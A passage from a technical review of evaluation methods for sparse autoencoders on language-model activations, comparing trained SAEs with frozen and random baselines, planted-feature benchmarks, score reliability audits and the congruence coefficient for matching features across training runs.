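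The paper's significance tests also favour the trained SAEs. Five baselines, two architectures and three layers give 30 comparisons per score. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for single-latent probing and in 20 for editing. If the baselines were as good at probing and editing, we would expect about three of those 60 tests to be significant, but 41 were. The tests are not independent, because all five baselines are compared with the same trained runs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

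Much of the apparent equality between trained and partly random dictionaries comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The trained SAE was significantly better than this baseline in only two of 12 probing and editing comparisons, but beat the completely frozen baselines in 39 of 48. The claim that partly random dictionaries match trained ones therefore depends heavily on whether the soft-frozen decoder is a suitable random baseline.

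A non-significant difference is also weak evidence of equality when there are only three runs. On layer 12, the trained BatchTopK SAE beat the covariance version of the frozen decoder on probing by a non-significant 0.029, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.08. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with an advantage of more than a third of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. For editing, the interval for the difference between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs runs from about −0.11 to 0.09. To show that two SAEs are equivalent, a researcher would have to choose the largest difference that doesn't matter and show that the whole interval lies within it.

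Percentages of the raw scores understate the gaps, because guessing already gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues report that the best frozen baseline lost 4.0% on single-latent probing in this layer. But the trained SAE gains 0.221 over guessing and the best baseline gains 0.192, which is 13% less. By this measure, the soft-frozen decoder loses 28% and the uniform frozen encoder 38%.

Editing scores have a similar floor. An edit that changes nothing never makes the intended change but leaves all the other facts alone, so it should score about 0.5. One failed baseline supports this. On Llama-3-8B, the covariance version of the frozen decoder with JumpReLU explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The other completely frozen baselines on that layer did hardly better, scoring between 0.482 and 0.498. The trained SAEs reached only 0.53,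 so editing scores on that layer are weak evidence of feature quality. The same is true of layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On layer 12, where scores can rise further above the floor, the frozen decoders scored far below the trained SAEs.

For auto-interpretability, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline because the score depends only on when a latent is active, which the decoder baselines are free to learn. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, so some random directions are interpretable but most are not. The trained SAE averaged 0.90.

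Using a random decoder lowers probing scores only slightly. A high probing score shows that some latent tracks the concept, but not that the latent's decoder direction is meaningful.

### Is the soft-frozen decoder random?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it allows considerable learning. Let s be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The decoder direction

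d = 0.8s + 0.6u

also has length one, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with s and 0.6 with u. Training can choose u freely among the perpendicular directions, and nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to s, because two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. Almost any latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature, roughly 30 times the chance level.

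Training an SAE can also move whichever latent starts nearest to a feature. Among 73,728 random starting directions, the nearest typically has a similarity of about 0.09 with a given feature. Moving that latent as far towards the feature as the limit allows raises the similarity to about 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't learn features except by luck. They calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted distance of at least one starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but it concerns only exact alignment. A latent that can't point straight at the feature can still point much more towards it than any random direction would.

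Several latents together can do better still. Suppose ten latents with perpendicular starting directions all tilt towards the same feature, as far as the limit allows, and are active together with equal values. Their random parts point in different directions and partly cancel, while their learned parts add up. The sum has a cosine similarity of

(10 × 0.6) / √(10 × 0.64 + 100 × 0.36) ≈ 0.92

with the feature. This would use ten of the 160 active latents, so an SAE could not do it for every feature. But it shows how a dictionary can represent features well even though no single latent matches one.

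Korznikov and colleagues also tried limits of 0.9 and 0.95. The table shows the results for these limits alongside those for the fully trained SAE and the completely frozen decoder. All results are for BatchTopK on layer 12 with uniform starting directions.

| Minimum similarity with start | Possible similarity with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
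|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They point out that probing and editing scores change little between 0.8 and 0.95, and conclude that these scores are insensitive to how much the decoder learns. The frozen decoder results suggest otherwise for editing, because most of the decline in the editing score comes between 0.95 and 1, the value at which the decoder is frozen. Explained variance also falls sharply there, from 0.691 to 0.430. Letting each direction turn by only 18 degrees therefore recovers over 60% of the lost explained variance and about three quarters of the lost editing score. A limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, about 15 times the chance level.

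On probing, by contrast, the frozen decoder scores about as well as the soft-frozen ones. This makes sense because probing uses only the latent values, and the encoder is free to learn in both cases.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was 0.80, close to the final 0.86, while most decoder directions had moved little. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may undergo "lazy training", in which many tiny adjustments reduce the error without giving the latents new meanings. But they compared the directions with their starting values only during the first 10% of training, and directions can keep changing after the error levels off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs trained on a small arithmetic model stopped improving at reconstruction by epoch 20, but the similarity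 between decoders from separate runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

The soft-frozen decoder is thus better understood as a constrained SAE than as a null model, but it is still useful for testing the scores. A researcher who treats a mostly random decoder direction as the network's own feature would be badly misled, and the editing score doesn't detect the problem. The soft-frozen decoder can score well without accurate directions, but this doesn't show that random directions alone are enough.

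### Choosing one latent from 73,728

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large dictionaries inflate probing scores, because some of their tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. This could happen in two ways, and testing on new text prevents only one of them.

If the latents were pure noise, the best one would still score above chance on the texts used to choose it. With 1,000 texts, half of them positive, a useless yes-or-no latent averages 0.5 accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The best of 73,728 would be about 4.3 standard deviations above that average, at 0.57. On new texts, its accuracy would fall back to 0.5.

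Random directions in real activations are not pure noise, however, because each overlaps slightly with the direction that separates the two classes. Suppose that the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the averages of the two classes are 10 apart along one direction. A classifier that uses this direction is almost perfect. A direction with a cosine similarity of c to it sees a separation of only 10c, so its accuracy is

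Φ(5c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a typical random direction, c is about 0.02 and the accuracy is 54%. For the best of 73,728, c is about 0.09 and the accuracy is 67%. This accuracy carries over to new texts because the overlap is real. Yet the latent is not a feature for the concept, since it is almost perpendicular to the right direction.

Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, so the best random direction could do better than this. With ten times as many latents, the best similarity would rise only from about 0.09 to 0.10, and the accuracy only from 67% to 69%.

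The frozen baselines correct for this effect because their latents are selected from a pool of the same size as the trained SAE's. A probing accuracy of 0.72 means little on its own, but a reliable advantage over a frozen encoder of the same size would show that the learned activation patterns contribute to the accuracy.

Probing with five latents also addresses an objection that Korznikov and colleagues anticipate, that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of latents, so testing latents individually misses what they have learned. They reply that even with five latents, the best baseline was only 3.0% to 7.9% worse than the trained SAE. But on layer 12, the trained SAE's lead over the soft-frozen decoder grew from 0.06 with one latent to 0.13 with five. Five latents is also a very small group for a dictionary of this size, so this is a limited test of the objection.

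A good probing score does not require an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) takes a dictionary directly from the unembedding matrix of Gemma 3-4B. On four datasets, this dictionary reached between 92% and 100% of a trained SAE's accuracy above chance, and it matched the SAE when the probe used 50 latents. The language model learned this dictionary during its own training, so it is not a random baseline. The comparison tests whether training an SAE adds anything to directions the model already provides, which is a harder standard than beating random ones.

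### Random dictionaries in other studies

In some other studies, random dictionaries did clearly worse. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used an SAE with 65,536 latents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict from a clinical trial's plan whether the trial would finish or stop early. For comparison, Shen built an untrained dictionary of the same size from random encoder directions, and kept the 24 largest values for each token in both dictionaries. A neuron baseline used the activation coordinates directly.

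A language model named each latent that the prediction used. Another model then had to identify the passages that activated the latent from the name alone. In the standard test, these were the passages that activated it most. A harder test also included passages that activated it weakly. A name passed if the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing, was at least 0.7.

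Shen also used 1,000 trials in which experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen chose the best latent on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. The last row of the table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on completed and terminated trials.

| Measure | SAE | Random dictionary | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that passed the standard test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
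| Names that passed the harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Expert attributes detected with an F1 score above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Accuracy in predicting completion | 64.8% | 62.9% | 56.9% |

The random dictionary predicted the outcome nearly as well as the SAE (95% interval for the difference: −1.2 to 4.9 points). Random combinations of the activations evidently retain enough information about the trial to predict the outcome, although that information is harder to describe.

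The naming results favour the SAE partly because of how Shen selected the latents. The SAE's prediction model could use only latents whose names had already passed an earlier test, whereas the random directions were not screened. Only 16% of the 11,082 SAE latents that Shen originally named had passed. That test differed somewhat, so the 16% isn't directly comparable with the random dictionary's 20%, but it suggests that screening explains much of the gap.

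The test on expert attributes provides better evidence because it searched both dictionaries in full. Selecting from a large dictionary helped both equally, but the SAE still detected three times as many attributes as the random dictionary, with an average F1 score of 0.40 compared with 0.22.

Even so, this random dictionary was easier to beat than a frozen encoder would have been. It had no learned thresholds, and Shen found that its latents were active on almost any text. Shen also studied only one layer of one model and drew only one random dictionary, so the results don't show how much scores vary between random dictionaries.

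*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a transformer trained on patients' disease histories. It measures how well explicit rules can predict when each latent is active. The median Matthews correlation was 0.70 for the SAE and 0.22 for random directions, while applying thresholds to the network's own coordinates gave the highest score, 0.75. The random dictionary also left 67% of the variance unexplained, but it beat the SAE on some measures of how strongly latents are associated with particular contexts. A dictionary's rank can therefore depend on which property the researcher measures.

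In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied the frozen-decoder baseline to AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that summarize satellite images as one vector for each 10-metre patch of land. Their SAEs had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active at a time. For AlphaEarth, the trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, while the frozen-decoder baseline left 22%. For Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%.

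The trained SAE had no such advantage on the main measure of whether latents have a single meaning. This measure counts how many of 20 groups of land types, such as water and cropland, each latent can detect. For AlphaEarth, 88% of the trained latents detected at most one group, compared with 89% of the latents with a frozen decoder. A typical coordinate of the original vectors detected 12 groups.

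Sparsity alone explains this. Benson and colleagues counted a group as detected if the AUROC was at least 0.65. If a latent is active on a fraction p of a group's patches and on none outside the group, its AUROC is 0.5 + p/2, so it has to be active on at least 30% of the group's patches. But the average latent is active on only 16 of every 1,024 patches, or 1.6%. Most latents are therefore active too rarely to detect any group, and 80% of the trained ones detected none. A latent can score well on this measure just by being rarely active, and both SAEs are designed to have rarely active latents.

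Training did slightly better on two of Benson and colleagues' other measures. For example, in one run each, the trained latents together detected 140 land classes at a lower threshold, compared with 129 for the frozen decoder. They conclude that researchers should always report interpretability scores next to such a baseline.

These studies contradict Korznikov and colleagues less directly than the numbers make it appear. Random dictionaries do worst on tests that require accurate reconstruction, or a latent that is active on most examples of a concept and few other inputs. They do best on tests that require only some useful information about a concept, or where sparsity itself raises the score.

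### The frozen-baseline protocol

Korznikov and colleagues turn their experiment into a procedure for anyone who proposes a new type of SAE:

1. Train the three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Draw the random directions from the covariance of the activations for the frozen decoder, and uniformly for the other two.
2. Evaluate all four SAEs on every measure used to argue that the new SAE has learned meaningful features.
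3. Repeat the training with several random seeds, if possible, to check that the differences are stable.
4. Report the difference for each measure separately instead of giving one overall pass or fail.

Fixing the type of random directions in advance gives researchers one less way to pick a convenient baseline afterwards. The protocol would be stronger if they also decided in advance how large a difference would matter, and if they used more than three seeds. Given the variation on layer 12, researchers would need roughly eight runs of each SAE to detect a true probing difference of 0.03 about 80% of the time. At 12 hours per run, training the new SAE and its three baselines eight times each would take 16 days on one processor.

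The baselines also test different claims. The frozen encoder tests whether learning when to activate latents improves the score, so it is the right reference for descriptions and probing. The frozen decoder tests whether learning the decoder directions improves the score, so it is the right reference for reconstruction and editing, where those directions matter. The soft-frozen decoder tests whether a score can distinguish accurate directions from ones tilted only roughly into place.

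Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also treats them this way, and as a complement to its own audit of noise in benchmark scores. A trained SAE that fails to beat a baseline may still have real features, because the measure may not detect the difference.

Passing is modest evidence too. It shows that training the restricted part of the SAE improved the score, which could happen because the SAE learned the network's features or because it adapted to the covariance of the activations. Trained SAEs pass on explained variance in every comparison, yet in the same group's experiments with artificial data, SAEs that reconstructed well often recovered few of the true features. The baselines also give one score for a whole dictionary, so passing does not show that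 any particular latent matches a real feature.

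## Do the tests find features that were planted?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so no experiment on a language model can show directly what share of them an SAE has found. Researchers can instead build artificial activations from features they have chosen and check whether an SAE recovers them. Psychologists judged rules for counting factors in the same way, using simulated test scores with a known number of factors. The SAE test is stricter because it checks the features' directions as well as their number.

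Planted features can also test the evaluation scores. If a score measures feature quality, SAEs that recover more of the planted features should score higher.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, which gives 32 features per coordinate, the same ratio as the latents in their Gemma SAEs. Each artificial activation is

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

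where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, which varies around 1. In one version of the data, every feature is active in 0.625% of samples. In the other, the rates range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features that researchers see in practice. Both versions have about 20 active features per sample, and the features are independent.

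The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the data. Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation from its first few latents, then from a larger group, and finally from all of them, which encourages it to represent general features in its earliest latents.

The measure of recovery was the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the nearest decoder direction. The nearest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.34, so a value above 0.8 is far above chance.

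With equal rates, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The table shows the other results.

| Feature rates | SAE | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 0.67 | Almost none |
| Unequal | TopK | 0.71 | 43% |
| Unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |

With equal rates, the BatchTopK SAE had only three of the 3,200 features above 0.8. With unequal rates, all four SAEs had the same explained variance, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others.

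Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which allows exactly 20 active latents in every sample, whereas the other SAEs only have to average 20. Because their frozen versions of TopK scored about as well as the trained one on real activations, they conclude that its success was an artifact of the simple setup. That doesn't follow, because by their own argument these scores can't show whether an SAE has found real features.

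### Why good reconstruction need not mean recovery

An explained variance of 0.67 is less impressive than it sounds, because a dictionary can reach about 0.65 while ignoring the planted features. It only needs two latents for each coordinate, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Each coordinate is a sum of about 20 small contributions, so its values are roughly normal, and keeping the 20 largest in magnitude of 100 such values preserves about 65% of the variance. The three SAEs that failed did barely better than this.

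Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder can activate many wrong latents. If it reads each feature along its true direction, the other active features add interference with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. Around 40 inactive features will then have readings above 1, the typical reading of an active feature. Only 20 latents can be active, so many of them will be wrong.

Rare features are also a problem because missing them barely increases an SAE's loss. In the data where features were active at unequal rates, the most frequent 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all activity, and the least frequent 57% for only about 1.4%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features.

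Recovery also depends on the number of active latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that had stored 22 features well in eight dimensions. The table gives averages over three runs. A feature counts as recovered if its similarity is at least 0.90.

| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
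| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had the fewest correct features. An SAE with more active latents than the input has dimensions can reconstruct almost any vector exactly, so training it to reduce this error does little to make it learn the right directions.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, using the standard penalty on the sum of the latent values. Between four and eight features were active on average. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the average share of features recovered at a similarity of 0.95 was at most 3.6% in any setting. Doubling the training time made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it, and neither did the usual method of training on small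 batches. Recovery probably failed because at least 75 latents were active on the average sample, more than the number of dimensions. Even the strongest penalty left nearly half of the latents active, so the experiment provides little evidence about SAEs that are as sparse as the data.

Too few active latents can also cause errors. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is too low. If two features usually occur together, one latent that points between them reconstructs both fairly well and leaves room for another latent to be active.

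### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

Independent features are unrealistic, since a text about a golden retriever is also about a dog. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of artificial activations whose features are related in this way. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 34 are active on average.

Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree starts with one general feature, which has four more specific features below it, each with four of its own, and so on for three levels below the first. A feature can be active only when the one directly above it is, and at most one feature in each group of four can be active at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The generator also adds weaker correlations across the whole set. It draws correlated normal random numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature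 whose number exceeds a threshold set by its rate. A rate of 40%, for instance, gives a threshold of 0.25.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They use these measures of recovery:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different planted feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarities. Random directions would score about 0.15.
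- Uniqueness is the number of different features that are the best match for some latent, divided by the number of latents.
- The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature.

No SAE came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes given the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate.

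Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Their more flexible encoder had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

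Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on this benchmark. They measured recovery as the average similarity between each planted feature and its nearest latent.

| SAE | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Similarity, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Similarity, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
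| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Here more active latents improved recovery, unlike in the eight-dimensional example, perhaps because 100 active latents is still far below the 768 dimensions. Matryoshka SAEs came last, although they did best for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK. The two groups used different measures and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted part of the Matryoshka loss to prevent latents from becoming inactive. Poor recovery of planted features may therefore reflect how researchers trained an SAE as well as its type.

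### The smallest reliable difference

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled the standard suite of evaluations for SAEs on language models. David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six of them. Besides auto-interpretability, sparse probing and the RAVEL editing test, these include:

- **sae-probes**, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five
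- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)**, which trains a classifier on texts where two attributes, such as profession and gender, always go together. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)**, which switches off the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for other professions.

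Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, a public one for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, and changed only the random seed. Let s be the standard deviation of the five scores. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of s√2, and the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

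| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, intended changes only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
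| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The overall RAVEL score is much steadier than the two parts it averages, because when one goes up the other tends to go down.

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE once when they varied L0 from 80 to 320, and the gaps between trained and frozen SAEs in one-latent probing ranged from 0.001 to 0.07. Any gap below 0.035 could be due to evaluation noise alone. The same formula gives thresholds between 0.012 and 0.024 for three other public SAEs in the audit, so 0.035 is a cautious threshold for this source of noise.

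But the audit's threshold doesn't account for differences between training runs. In the three-run results for layer 12, one-latent probing scores for the trained BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.026, almost three times the evaluation noise. On that basis, a gap between single runs would have to be nearly 0.06 to be reliable, even if we knew the standard deviations exactly. The gap at an L0 of 225, where the trained SAE scored 0.70 and the frozen encoder 0.65, is smaller than that.

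The same caution applies to the auto-interpretability scores of 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Each came from one run with 200 latents, whereas the threshold of 0.016 is for 1,000 latents. In the audit's runs with 200 latents, the standard deviation was about 0.01, so the gap of 0.02 is unreliable.

### Scores that fall during training

A useful score should generally improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, auto-interpretability and the overall RAVEL score all improved. For all four SAEs, TPP improved with 10 or fewer latents switched off but fell with 50 or more.

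SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents. The steeper decline was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, which is large for a score often between 0.1 and 0.3. A researcher who relied on SCR would conclude that training had made this SAE worse.

Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs with three seeds each to see whether the scores could detect small design changes. Only seven of 34 scores clearly did, and four of those measured reconstruction or related basic properties. For one-latent sparse probing, the design accounted for 5% of the variance in scores and the training seed for 71%. A different design scored highest with each seed, though this would happen by chance 38% of the time.

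### Do higher scores mean better recovery?

Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their rankings by each score with their rankings by MCC. Auto-interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so they could not be tested this way. Each artificial probing task was to predict whether a particular planted feature was active. The table gives the rank correlations for features frequent enough that an SAE of this size should learn them.

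| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing is the most trustworthy of the three tests. For combinations of features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active", its correlation with recovery reached 0.87 with 16 latents. For single features too rare for the SAE to track, the correlation with one latent was 0.01, as it should be. Its main weakness is that scores get close to the maximum while SAEs still differ in recovery. With 16 latents, probes on almost every SAE were more than 99% accurate on single features, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

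TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 latents were unrelated to recovery of the planted features. SCR seems to track recovery reasonably well at 10 latents, but at 500 latents, SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score lower. SCR's correlation with recovery at 10 latents also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the planted features were active. Those tests used only five trained SAEs each, so the exact values are uncertain.

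### Random, shuffled and perfect controls

With artificial data, researchers can also build a correct SAE to use as a control, which they can't do with real models. Chanin built one whose decoder contains the first 4,096 planted features and whose latents always have the correct values. On SCR with 10 latents, this SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

On Gemma-2-2B, where no perfect SAE is available, Chanin made two damaged versions of a public SAE with about 16,000 latents. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so each latent was active at the right times but added the wrong vector. The other used random weights, with a threshold that kept L0 about the same.

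| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or auto-interpretability, which confirms that those scores depend only on the encoder. The random SAE did clearly worse than the original on both, but on sparse probing it still beat guessing by about two thirds as much as the original did. Without the control, a researcher could mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

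RAVEL distinguished the damaged SAEs much more sharply than it did the frozen ones on the same layer, which scored between 0.40 and 0.74 at an L0 of 160. Training had adapted the free half of each frozen SAE to its random half, whereas the encoder and decoder of the damaged SAEs did not fit each other at all. A score can therefore detect a badly broken SAE but miss one that was trained to compensate for random directions.

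### What planting assumes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when activations really are sums of sparse features is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only be harder. Correlation and hierarchy among features plausibly do make recovery harder, but the number of dimensions also matters. If features have random directions and similar strengths, interference is about the square root of the ratio of active features to dimensions. That is 0.45 in the experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, 0.21 in SynthSAEBench, and 0.26 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B if 160 features are active. Failure in the 100-dimensional experiment may therefore exaggerate the difficulty in Gemma-2-2B.

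Success is also limited evidence, because the researcher built the artificial activations as sparse sums of fixed directions. Recovering those directions can't show that a language model's activations have the same form. Some of a model's concepts may not correspond to single directions, and nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly they correlate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these limits and add that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to simulate.

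Simulations of test scores have the same weakness, since most generate the data from the factor model. Revised parallel analysis, for example, did better than Horn's procedure on such data but worse once Lim and Jahng added minor factors. An equivalent test for SAEs would add a dense Gaussian part to the planted features, or spread some of them over curved surfaces, and count the latents that correspond to nothing the researcher planted.

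## Does a feature that reappears in a second training run exceed chance?

A feature that reappears in a second training run usually exceeds chance by a wide margin, because two random directions in a space of many hundreds of dimensions are almost never similar enough to count as a match. However, the two runs share their data, their loss and sometimes their starting values, and any of these can produce the same artefact in both. A real feature can also fail to reappear in the second run.

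### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Psychologists have the same problem when two studies give the same tests to different people and each finds a factor that looks like, say, anxiety. Their usual measure of agreement is the congruence coefficient, named after the psychologist Ledyard Tucker. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the loadings of test j in the two studies, it is

φ = Σaⱼbⱼ / √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two lists of loadings. It is 1 if the loadings are proportional and −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs.

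Researchers have proposed cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.95, which *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes as mostly rules of thumb. One convention, based on practitioners' judgments of how similar pairs of factors looked, treats 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and values above 0.95 as equality.

The congruence coefficient can be fairly high even when two studies' loadings follow different patterns, because it does not subtract the average loading. Suppose three tests load 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on a factor in one study and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the other. The congruence is 1.00/1.16, or 0.86, although the order of the loadings is reversed.

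### Agreement between random factors

Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, used simulations to find how similar factors become by chance. They matched pairs of random factor patterns, which, as they explained in a 1979 erratum, meant transforming both patterns to make them as similar as possible. Paunonen (1997) found that Procrustes rotation, which turns one solution towards another, also raises the congruence of random factors.

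Two random lists of 20 loadings typically have a congruence of about 0.22 in absolute value. But if each study keeps five random factors and the researcher can transform both solutions, the best-matched pair will typically reach about 0.78. With nine factors, the number Armstrong and Soelberg got from random ratings, it will reach about 0.98, which passes even the strictest cut-off although neither study contains any structure.

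Two factors can be more alike than chance would produce and still be different, so a significance test against chance does not settle whether they are the same. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* points out that such tests often give significant results for congruence values below 0.80, even when the factors are known to differ.

### Matching latents between runs

For SAEs, researchers normally compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is the same formula with coordinates in place of tests. They don't rotate either dictionary, so they avoid the inflation that rotation causes. But they have to decide which latents to compare, because a latent's position in its dictionary is arbitrary.

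In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They did this once for encoder vectors and once for decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

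Choosing the most similar feature from a large dictionary raises the similarity expected by chance, to about 0.09 for the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how this chance similarity rises if the directions fill fewer than 2,304 dimensions.

| Dimensions | Typical size of similarity between two random directions | Nearest of 73,728 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
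| 100 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 29 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

Real activations vary much more along some directions than along others, so the first row is too optimistic. If the random directions have a covariance matrix with the invented eigenvalues used earlier, where the jth is 277/j, the nearest one typically has a similarity of a little over 0.4, about the same as in a space of 100 dimensions.

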